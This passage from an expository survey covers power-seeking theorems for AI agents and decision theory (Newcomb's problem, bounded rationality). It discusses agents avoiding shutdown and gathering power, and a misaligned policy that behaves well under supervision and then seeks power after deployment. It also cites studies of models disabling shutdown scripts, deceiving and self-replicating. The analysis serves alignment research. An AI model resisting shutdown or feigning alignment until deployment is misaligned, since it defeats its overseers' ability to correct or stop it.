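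No direction is best for every reward function. An agent that gets reward only in the shutdown state should shut down. "Most" therefore needs a definition, and Turner and colleagues define it by counting permutations. Take any reward function $R$ and list every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. This list is the orbit of $R$. If the options after action $a$ include a renamed copy of the options after action $a'$, and no other action leads to the same states, then

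$$\#\{R'\in\mathrm{orbit}(R):\ \text{only } a \text{ is optimal}\}\;\ge\;\#\{R'\in\mathrm{orbit}(R):\ \text{only } a' \text{ is optimal}\}$$

where "only" compares the two actions with each other. To see why, suppose that going left is better under some assignment of rewards. Swap the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right, and going right becomes better. Two different assignments that favour left never turn into the same assignment that favours right, so left cannot win the count.

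Avoiding shutdown can be optimal for most permutations of a reward function. Suppose an agent maximizes its average reward over an endless life and can reach 100 states, including shutdown, and stay in any of them forever. Each state has a different reward. Only the state where the agent settles affects its average, and shutdown has the highest reward in 1 percent of the permutations. In the other 99 percent, the agent has to avoid shutdown because it could never leave.

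Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the best value the agent can get from there, not counting the reward for the state it is already in:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of ½, the average of one draw. The states where the agent can settle in the right-hand room have a power of ⅔, the average of the better of two draws. The corresponding state on the left has a power of 0.59 at $\gamma=0.9$, because the agent can visit its neighbour only every other step. Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which doesn't have to involve power over others. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of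 other agents.

### Retargetable decision rules

This theorem assumes that agents are exact maximizers, but its counting argument barely relies on this assumption. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker property, retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its parameters can redirect its choice from the first set to the second. A parameter might be a utility function, or the reward function developers give to a training algorithm.

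One example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and the table gives the chance of survival under four decision rules. The optimal chooser takes the outcome with the highest utility, and the minimizer takes the one with the lowest. The Boltzmann chooser selects each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the outcome's utility and the temperature $T$ is 1. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

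| Ghost, cherry, apple | Optimal | Boltzmann | Satisficer | Minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.007 | ½ | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0.007 | ½ | 1 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0.993 | ½ | 1 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 0.993 | ½ | 1 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |

The optimal chooser, the Boltzmann chooser and the minimizer favour survival in four permutations and death in two. The satisficer favours survival in two and is evenly split between survival and death in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli's caption states that all four rules favour survival in two thirds of permutations. This is wrong for the satisficer, though its average chance of survival is two thirds. The tendency towards survival still holds for the satisficer, because no permutation makes it favour death.

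The averages agree because, across the six permutations, each outcome has each utility equally often. A rule that depends only on utilities therefore chooses each outcome a third of the time on average. Two of the three outcomes require survival, so even the minimizer, which always gets the worst available result, tends to stay alive. The tendency therefore doesn't come from the agent's competence at getting what it wants.

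The general theorem requires $n$ permutations of the parameter, each of which redirects the choice from set $A$ to set $B$, and which never lead from different starting points to the same result. If $p(B\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the rule picks an outcome in $B$ when its parameter is $\theta$, then within every orbit

$$\#\{\theta:\ p(B\mid\theta)>p(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\;n\cdot\#\{\theta:\ p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\}$$

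For the optimal Pac-Man player, $n$ is 2. Two permutations favour death. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's turns them into two that favour survival, and swapping it with the apple's turns them into two others that do. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule is retargetable in this way if its choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options and the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller one.

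The tendency fails for a rule that ignores its parameter, such as Turner and Tadepalli's "stubborn" rule, which always chooses the ghost. Epsilon-optimality does not guarantee the tendency either. An epsilon-optimal player could choose the ghost whenever its utility is within $\epsilon$ of the best, and choose the best outcome otherwise. With $\epsilon=1$ the table's first column stays the same, but with $\epsilon=5$ the player dies in four of the six permutations. If all three utilities lie within $\epsilon$ of one another, the player always dies. The result therefore holds unchanged for bounded agents whose errors depend only on utilities, but it can fail for agents whose errors favour a particular outcome.

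The count also depends on whether the parameter assigns rewards to actions or to the situations the player might eventually reach. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first actions. Suppose four lead to death and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If rewards are assigned to actions and one action has the highest reward, that action is fatal in four fifths of the permutations. If rewards are assigned to situations, most permutations favour the ladder, because a living player can reach far more situations.

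The theorem may not apply to weak learners, because changing the parameter may not change their behavior. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, cannot learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewarding it for objects in other rooms won't get it to leave. If an algorithm can explore the next three rooms, its designers can get it to leave for a sword by swapping the rewards for keys and swords. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since a useful algorithm is one that developers can direct to many tasks. On this view, today's limits on computation and exploration suppress power-seeking only until those limits are lifted.

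### How training picks a parameter

Turner (2022) predicts in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. But developers don't choose objectives at random. Turner and colleagues note that their count weights every permutation equally, although some are more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

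Unequal probabilities can easily reverse the result of counting permutations. Suppose that shutdown takes the place of the ghost, and that training makes each of the two permutations that favour shutdown 100 times as likely as each of the other four. An optimal agent then avoids shutdown with a probability of 4/204, or about 2 percent, even though it does so under four of the six permutations. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. A theorem that assumes nothing about designers can show at most that they need to exercise some judgement, not how hard it is to exercise good judgement.

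Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the theorem to trained agents. They assume that an agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and they consider every goal that fits its training. A goal fits if the agent's behaviour was optimal for it in all the states the agent visited. Rewards for unvisited states don't affect whether a goal fits, so permuting them turns one fitting goal into another. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down and from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training.

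Suppose the agent could instead reach another state on its tenth step and stay there. At $\gamma=0.9$ its discounted number of visits to that state would be $0.9^9/0.1$, or about 3.9, whereas it collects the reward for shutdown only once. If the reward is 8 for shutdown and 2 for the other state, shutting down is slightly better, at 8 against 7.7. With the rewards swapped, staying in the other state is far better, at 31 against 2. Every reachable state with more than one discounted visit allows a swap like this. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine states are enough for 90 percent. A less patient agent has fewer such states. At $\gamma=0.8$ the state in the example counts for only 0.67 visits, which is below the threshold of one.

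To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly from those that fit. They call this a simplifying assumption, and their own example suggests that it is false. In the game CoinRun, agents learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. Training had failed to determine the goal, but a goal drawn uniformly would assign arbitrary rewards to all unfamiliar states, giving the agent no particular reason to run to the end of the level. The agents had learned something closely related to what training rewarded. The theorem also assumes that rewards are never negative. If they could be, an agent might prefer shutdown because it would end its losses. Finally, the result does not cover agents that can still reach familiar states, such as a robot that developers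 switch off in the building where they trained it.

There are other arguments that training might favour power-seeking goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a highly capable policy with a broad misaligned goal would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. This would earn it high reward, so training would reinforce the misaligned goal. After deployment, the policy might seek power more openly. The argument depends on training producing such a goal in a policy that understands its supervision well enough to wait, which could happen even if most goals didn't favour power. Counting permutations is little help in estimating how likely that is.

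### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Some philosophers reject the inference at an earlier stage. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. To find out what is worth pursuing, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent whose desires are chosen at random. Such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires preserving one's goals.) Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival or resources. The biases can conflict, since an option that gives the agent more choices later may leave more to chance, and Gallow does not know which bias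 would be stronger in general.

However, comparing whole plans can give a different result from comparing first steps. Suppose an agent has 100 plans, 99 of which begin with earning money, and random desires make each plan best equally often. Any two plans are then equally likely to be the better one, but 99 percent of agents will begin by earning money. Gallow's method also treats an agent's desires about different possible worlds as independent, but an agent that likes one outcome will usually like similar outcomes too.

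Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that arguments for catastrophe also need the claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown or keeping options open falls far short of that. Similarly, most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank if they could get away with it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

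Thorstad's most effective example replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. With four dream states and two outcomes outside, all valued differently, the best outcome is a dream in two thirds of the ways to assign the values. If agents would in fact enter Dreamland, developers would have an easy way to make them harmless. More plausibly, an agent would regard all the dreams as much the same and treat Dreamland like ordinary shutdown. In that case, counting states does little to predict its choice, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on such a count.

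I think this is a serious objection to using the count as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the older idea that survival is useful, because an agent that wants something in the outside world cannot get it from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has.

Thorstad also doubts that counting permutations measures how easily an agent could have turned out differently. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but upbringing and moral learning make it very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible acts increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but doesn't make a crime much more likely.

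*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. It describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about. An agent that maximizes expected utility is never worse off with a larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, an agent with randomly generated goals will almost surely prefer it and will accept some risk to get it. For example, if the stronger position is worth 0.9, the present one 0.6 and failure 0, the agent will try for the stronger position as long as the chance of failure is below one third.

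But in real choices, the lotteries available from one position rarely include all those available from the other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and make the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to ½ and leave each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it ½ instead of ⅓. So neither position has more power in a sense that predicts which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices without further assumptions about goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger if the agent has a good chance of gaining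 near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any goal.

The case for keeping options open is weaker for agents with limited computation, because Tarsney's agent needs no computation to compare its options. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes more thought. Suppose each option's value is a random number between 0 and 1, so that the best of $k$ options is worth $k/(k+1)$ on average. Suppose also that the agent must evaluate every option, and that each evaluation subtracts 0.1 from its result. The agent then ends up with an average of 0.40 from one option, 0.47 from two and 0.45 from three. Adding the third option leaves it worse off, which reverses the conclusion for ideal agents. If each evaluation subtracted less, the reversal would happen at a longer menu. An agent that can ignore surplus options without any deduction avoids the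 problem.

Thorstad further argues that capable language models understand human morality too well to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But Turner had already argued in his dissertation that an AI might know what people want without acting on it. A model whose only goal was to please its graders would also have refused.

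### Incentives and observed behaviour

An agent has an incentive to seek power if doing so would serve its goal, whether or not it ever tries. A learner that cannot find its way out of a room may have a strong incentive to leave and never do so, so a theorem about incentives does not predict how often agents will seek power. A language model might resist shutdown because its training data contains many stories in which machines do, without having any goal that survival would serve. Observing such resistance therefore does not confirm the theorem.

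The review by Uuk and colleagues looks for behaviour that instrumental convergence would lead us to expect in models available up to mid-2025. They rate the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" because it comes from few studies or narrow experimental settings. They call the evidence for autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without human help, "speculative" because one study suggested that models have this ability and another suggested that they don't. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments, but it is unclear whether the models were pursuing goals or matching patterns in artificial prompts. None of the 19 studies scored high on how well its findings would carry over to ordinary use. The studies were also selected partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results. Uuk and colleagues stress that weak evidence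 from these models does not refute the theoretical arguments, which may apply only to more capable systems.

To test whether an incentive explains a behaviour, an experimenter would have to change the goal and see whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose a model disables a shutdown script while working on a task. In a second version, shutting down completes the task. A model that treats survival as a means to finishing its work should resist shutdown in the first version and comply in the second. If it resists in both, it may value survival for its own sake or be repeating a habit. Raising what the model must sacrifice to resist would then show how much it would give up to stay on. That amount is what matters for Thorstad's claim about catastrophe, and it can't be found by counting reward functions.

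## Newcomb's problem and uncertainty about mathematics

In the power-seeking theorems, rewards depend on what the agent does and not on what anyone expects it to do. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, they depend on both. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. It can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all this and can no longer change the boxes' contents.

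| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

### Three decision theories

Evidential decision theory selects the action with the highest expected utility when the agent treats the action itself as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory selects the action whose effects have the highest expected utility and ignores what the action indicates about things it cannot affect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory of the same name, which selects the best output for the agent's decision procedure, assuming that everything else computing the same procedure gives the same output.

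The first two differ in a single term. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write $s$ for the hidden state of the world, here the contents of the opaque box. In slightly simplified form, the values of an action $a$ are

$$\text{evidential: }\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(s,a)\qquad\qquad\text{causal: }\sum_s P(s)\,u(s,a)$$

Suppose the predictor is right with probability $R$, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing then has an evidential value of $1{,}000{,}000R$, and two-boxing has a value of $1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000(1-R)$. One-boxing has the higher value when $R$ is above 0.5005. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. In the causal calculation, the probability that the box is full is the same for both actions, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more however good the predictor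 is.

Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, both give 7,336 for 6288 + 1048. An agent that imagines its procedure returning "take both" should therefore imagine that the predictor's model returned the same answer and that the box is empty. (For the same reason, such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma.)

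Functional and evidential theory disagree in a second case, set in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent following evidential theory in its simplest form would not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Agents following causal or functional theory would smoke, and the functional agent's reason is that the lesion does not compute anyone's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by considering which commitments a causal agent would make in advance. It would bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor examined it, but it would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because only the first commitment causes a better outcome.

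Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31 percent favoured two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and 21 percent favoured one-boxing. Sjölander (2026) writes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that there is still no consensus, partly because authors claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. One-boxers point out that they leave richer on average, and two-boxers reply that every one-boxer could have had another 1,000 dollars by taking both boxes.

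### Why AIXI's framework cannot express the problem

AIXI's environments respond only to the agent's actions. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, spells out what this excludes. The reward may depend on the action but not on the policy that produced it, nor on how likely the agent thought it was to act that way. For any two probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the agent might have given to its own action $a$,

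$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid a,\;P(a)=p]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid a,\;P(a)=q]$$

A predictor that examines the agent violates this condition. We can still write programs that resemble Newcomb's problem. One fills the opaque box by a coin toss before it reads the action, so AIXI's best response is to take both boxes. Another reads the action first and fills the box to match it 99 percent of the time, so AIXI's best response is to take only the opaque box. But choosing between these programs means deciding whether the action should count as evidence about the box, which is the question in dispute. Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that any formulation that separates the agent from its environment requires someone to specify in advance whether the agent acts causally, evidentially or in some other way.

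If AIXI met the predictor many times and tried both actions, it could learn that the second program fits its experience, and would then one-box. Its framework doesn't distinguish a box filled in response to an action from one filled on a correct forecast of that action. But when the reward depends on the agent's uncertainty, AIXI can't treat the prediction as a response to its action. Hoang gives an example with several boxes, one of which contains a prize. With two boxes, if the agent thinks it will take the left one with probability 70 percent, the predictor puts the prize in the right one. The agent therefore expects to miss the prize with probability 70 percent, and no way of choosing brings that below one half. With $n$ boxes, the probability is at least $1-1/n$. AIXI escapes this theorem only because nothing in its world can analyse it.

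Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) drop the restriction in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. Their extended environments can simulate the agent and base rewards on what it would have done in other circumstances. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments.

### Facts the agent has not worked out

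An agent that deliberates about its own choice has to be uncertain about it, so it cannot know every consequence of its own source code. If it is sure that it will take one box, it gives two-boxing probability zero, and calculating the evidential value of two-boxing means dividing by zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action some probability, even though its policy is deterministic. Functional decision theory has a related difficulty. A fixed procedure has only one output for a given input, so imagining a different output means imagining that a mathematical truth is false.

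Bounded agents are routinely uncertain about mathematical facts. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent choosing between a sure 0.6 and the value, 0 or 1, of the binary digit of pi in position $10^{100}$. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so standard Bayesian theory assumes that the agent already knows it. The theory only recommends computing the digit and betting accordingly, which no real agent can do. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, the sensible choice is surely the 0.6, but the theory cannot explain why.

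Knowing all mathematical consequences can also lead to contradiction. Suppose option $a_0$ pays ½, and option $a_1$ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ on this problem and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew what it would choose would also know both payoffs. If it chose $a_0$, $a_1$ would pay more, and if it chose $a_1$, $a_0$ would pay more. Such an agent cannot both know all mathematical consequences and choose the option that pays more, whatever its computing power.

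### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues replace the ideal with a requirement on how an agent behaves over an endless series of decisions. In round $t$ the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as $\alpha_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis $h$ recommends an option in every round and promises a reward $h_t$. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

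1. It does not overestimate. In the limit, the average of $\alpha_t-r_t$ is at most zero.
2. It has a reason for every rejection. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. Over those tests, the sum of $r_t-h_t$ must fall towards minus infinity.

Together, these conditions determine how the agent bets on pi. Suppose each round uses a new digit and the sure payment varies. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Because the promise is always met, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If the agent's tests are unrelated to the digits, the bet earns ½ on average, which is more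 than promised, so the agent's estimates must also approach or exceed ½. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it has to earn the larger of ½ and the sure payment on average. An agent that cannot predict the digits can do this only by betting on them when the sure payment is below ½ and taking the payment when it is above. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same holds for any option with a guaranteed payoff the agent can efficiently identify, and for any option whose payoffs look random to a program with the agent's resources.

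They also describe an algorithm that satisfies the requirement. In each round it holds an auction in which no hypothesis can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity. The algorithm needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates, and some extra time is provably unavoidable.

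Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is always right and rewards are scaled so that 1,001,000 dollars equals 1. The first hypothesis recommends one box and promises 0.999, which the agent always receives when it takes one box. The second recommends both boxes and promises 1, but when it wins an auction it pays about 1 and gets back 0.001. If their allowances in round $n$ are $1/n$ and $1/(4n)$, the second hypothesis can afford only three tests in the first million rounds, and the agent one-boxes in all the other rounds. The argument for taking both boxes compares the reward with what the other action would have earned from the same boxes. This comparison plays no part in the requirement, which uses only rewards the agent actually received.

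Judging the agent by its regret would restore the comparison, but low regret can be impossible to achieve. In the problem with the options $a_0$ and $a_1$, a deterministic agent always has regret, because the option it did not take would have given at least ½ more reward. An agent can keep its regret low if it randomizes in a way the environment cannot predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimizing regret may mean giving up reward the agent would actually have received. They report a similar obstacle for Garrabrant inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Maximizing expected utility with these probabilities works only if the agent randomizes its actions, because the probabilities are unreliable for actions the agent does not take.

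All these theorems concern the limit. An agent can choose badly in any finite number of rounds and still meet both conditions, so the theory doesn't determine the right choice for a single bet on pi or a single pair of boxes. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can set the right odds for one bet on an unproved conjecture. The agent also considers only the reward for the present round, so the results don't cover plans in which one decision prepares for the next. For a bounded agent in a repeated problem, however, the theory yields a definite recommendation, whereas the ideal either requires something impossible or leads to a contradiction.

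### Learners whose policy affects their reward

Ordinary reinforcement learners also learn from repeated decisions, but they may learn to two-box. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The predictor in their version knows the learner's policy but not which action the learner will draw from it. If the learner one-boxes with probability $p$, the opaque box contains 10 with probability $p$, and the transparent box always contains 5. The average rewards are then

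$$\text{one box: }10p\qquad\quad\text{both boxes: }10p+5\qquad\quad\text{whole policy: }5+5p$$

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10 per round. But at every value of $p$, the learner finds that two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. If it starts with $p=0.99$, one-boxing earns 9.9 on average and its occasional two-boxing earns 14.9, so it shifts towards two-boxing. As $p$ falls, both averages fall, and the learner ends up with 5 per round.

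Bell and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. If the learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the action it estimates to be best, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. The usual conclusion that these learners find the optimal policy therefore fails when rewards depend on the policy, even with unlimited data and computation.

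Less exploration can lead to a better result. A learner that always one-boxes has no evidence that two-boxing earns more, so it may keep earning 10. For a learner that does not explore everything, Bell and colleagues prove only the weaker condition that all the actions it continues to take have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, waits in one of them. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller does, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot do this, so its policy never converges. In simulations of a variant where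 the better policy is to choose one city two thirds of the time, a learner that mixed its actions more smoothly reliably found that policy, provided it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues note that if it predicts each individual action with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomize unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which rewards depend only on actions. At 90 percent accuracy, one-boxing earns an average of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so the learner comes to one-box. The auction algorithm above had a different result because the predictor foresaw its experiments. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can act almost randomly while someone who has its code knows the probabilities.

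Comparing whole policies avoids the trouble. Aryal and colleagues gave their infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worst case, a Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one. With predictor accuracy $\alpha$, a policy that one-boxes with probability $p$ has the expected reward

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\,]+(1-p)$$

This rises with $p$ when the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing is worth 9 and always two-boxing is worth 2. But the agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no unknowns to be cautious about. An ordinary expected-value maximizer that compared policies with the same formula would have made the same choices. The result supports evaluating policies instead of actions, but it is not evidence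 that worst-case planning helps. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn the value of a whole policy from experience, but say it remains to be seen how practical they are.

### How a real predictor could work

Predictors have limits too, and the best choice may depend on how the predictor makes its forecast. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor with enough money and few scruples could set up a real Newcomb's problem using statistics. It would sort people into categories, such as philosophy students, and predict that each person will choose as most people in their category did. These predictions could easily be more than 50.05 percent accurate. But the participants must not know too much. Someone who knows that philosophy students usually take both boxes, and that the predictor asked only about their studies, can infer before choosing that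 the opaque box is empty.

In the statistical case, Neal favours two-boxing. In one example, a town has Norwegians and Italians whose choices differ because of upbringing, books or genes, and a predictor is right 80 percent of the time. A participant's choice is then evidence about the box only because both have some unknown common cause. Neal thinks that two-boxing would clearly be right if the participant knew the cause, whatever it was, so not knowing it should make no difference. Defenders of evidential theory, such as the philosopher Arif Ahmed, reply that learning the cause changes the problem, because the choice then stops being evidence about the box.

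In Hoang's analysis, the evidential calculation can favour one-boxing even if such a predictor knows only slightly more than the agent. Suppose the predictor has all the agent's data and more, arrives at a probability $\omega$ that the agent will one-box, and fills the box with probability $\omega$. If the agent's own estimate is $p$, the expected chance of a full box is higher by $\mathrm{Var}(\omega)/(p(1-p))$ conditional on one-boxing than on two-boxing. One-boxing is better when this difference exceeds 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. At $p=½$, this requires the extra data to move the predictor's estimate by typically only 1.6 percentage points. If the predictor knows nothing that the agent does not, the variance is zero and the agent should take both boxes.

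To get near-perfect accuracy with people, Neal argues, a predictor would have to simulate their thoughts. A participant then cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. If they are real, one-boxing loses 1,000 dollars, but if they are the simulation, it puts a million in the box. With equal chances, and assuming that the simulated person wants the real one to be rich, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

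$$\tfrac12(-1{,}000)+\tfrac12(1{,}000{,}000)=499{,}500$$

Causal decision theory therefore recommends one-boxing instead of two-boxing. If the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice, the best policy is to one-box with probability 0.99983, which earns an average of eight cents more than a million dollars.

Simulating a person may be physically impossible, but if the agent is a program on a digital computer and all its inputs are artificial, a faster computer can run a copy and predict its choice perfectly. Neal is unsure whether the conclusion about people applies to such a program, because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program are two minds or one. The answer does not matter under functional decision theory, which evaluates only what the program should output wherever it runs.

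A third method is to read the code without running it, though this may offer little advantage for a complicated program. Bell and colleagues note that a predictor may be unable to extract exact action probabilities from source code and may have to estimate them by running it repeatedly. An agent with enough time could also run the predictor's program on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted, the same trick that defeats every general test for self-improvement. A predictor can rely on its forecast only if it has more computing time than the agent or if the agent does not want to be unpredictable.

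### Whether designers should care

Everitt and colleagues argue that problems like Newcomb's are common. Employers predict whether staff are trustworthy, parents predict what their children intend, and a prediction only slightly better than chance can matter when the stakes are high. AI systems are easier to predict than people because others may have their source code. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on random days. Other drivers don't know which day it is, so careful driving looks best in the test. Once thousands of these cars are on the road and known to be careful, people cut in front of them, and the test no longer predicts how well the cars will do. Researchers have already reported drivers bullying cautious autonomous cars.

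Sceptics doubt that the original problem will ever occur. Ahmed calls it science fiction, although he defends one-boxing, and Neal thinks that causal reasoning is correct in its supposed everyday analogues, such as deciding whether to vote. An agent's initial decision theory may also matter less if the agent can modify itself. A causal agent that expects to meet predictors would bind itself to one-boxing beforehand, as in the test that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but it would not do so for a prediction already made. Designers could also keep the agent's code secret. No decision theory protects against a predictor that rewards agents for how they choose, regardless of what they choose, for example by paying only those that choose whichever option comes first alphabetically.

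The strongest reason to care about Newcomb's problem is that people and other programs learn a system's habits and adapt to them. This already happens, and standard learners can handle it badly. A designer can address part of the problem by testing each policy among people who know that the system follows it. A single encounter with a near-perfect predictor is a weaker reason to choose one decision theory over another today, though such encounters become more plausible as programs increasingly deal with copies of one another.

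Designers may not be able to choose an agent's decision theory directly. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer, who scores each action by its expected utility, so the overseer's decision theory is involved as well as the agent's. Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate, and the overseer uses evidential reasoning to score the choice before anyone opens the opaque box. One-boxing then scores 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. Even an agent that uses causal decision theory will take one box, because its choice causes the score.

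Researchers can at least ask language models about Newcomb-like problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about them, some testing understanding and others attitude. In one question, the model must decide whether someone about to face a version with two transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask. A model's answers show which arguments it endorses when asked, but training that rewards its actions could still teach it to choose differently.

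## Cooperation between agents that predict each other

In Newcomb's problem, one party predicts and the other chooses. When two agents predict each other, each one's best choice depends on a forecast of a choice that depends on a forecast of its own. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
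| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, two ideal players who meet once both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

### Players who cannot count the rounds

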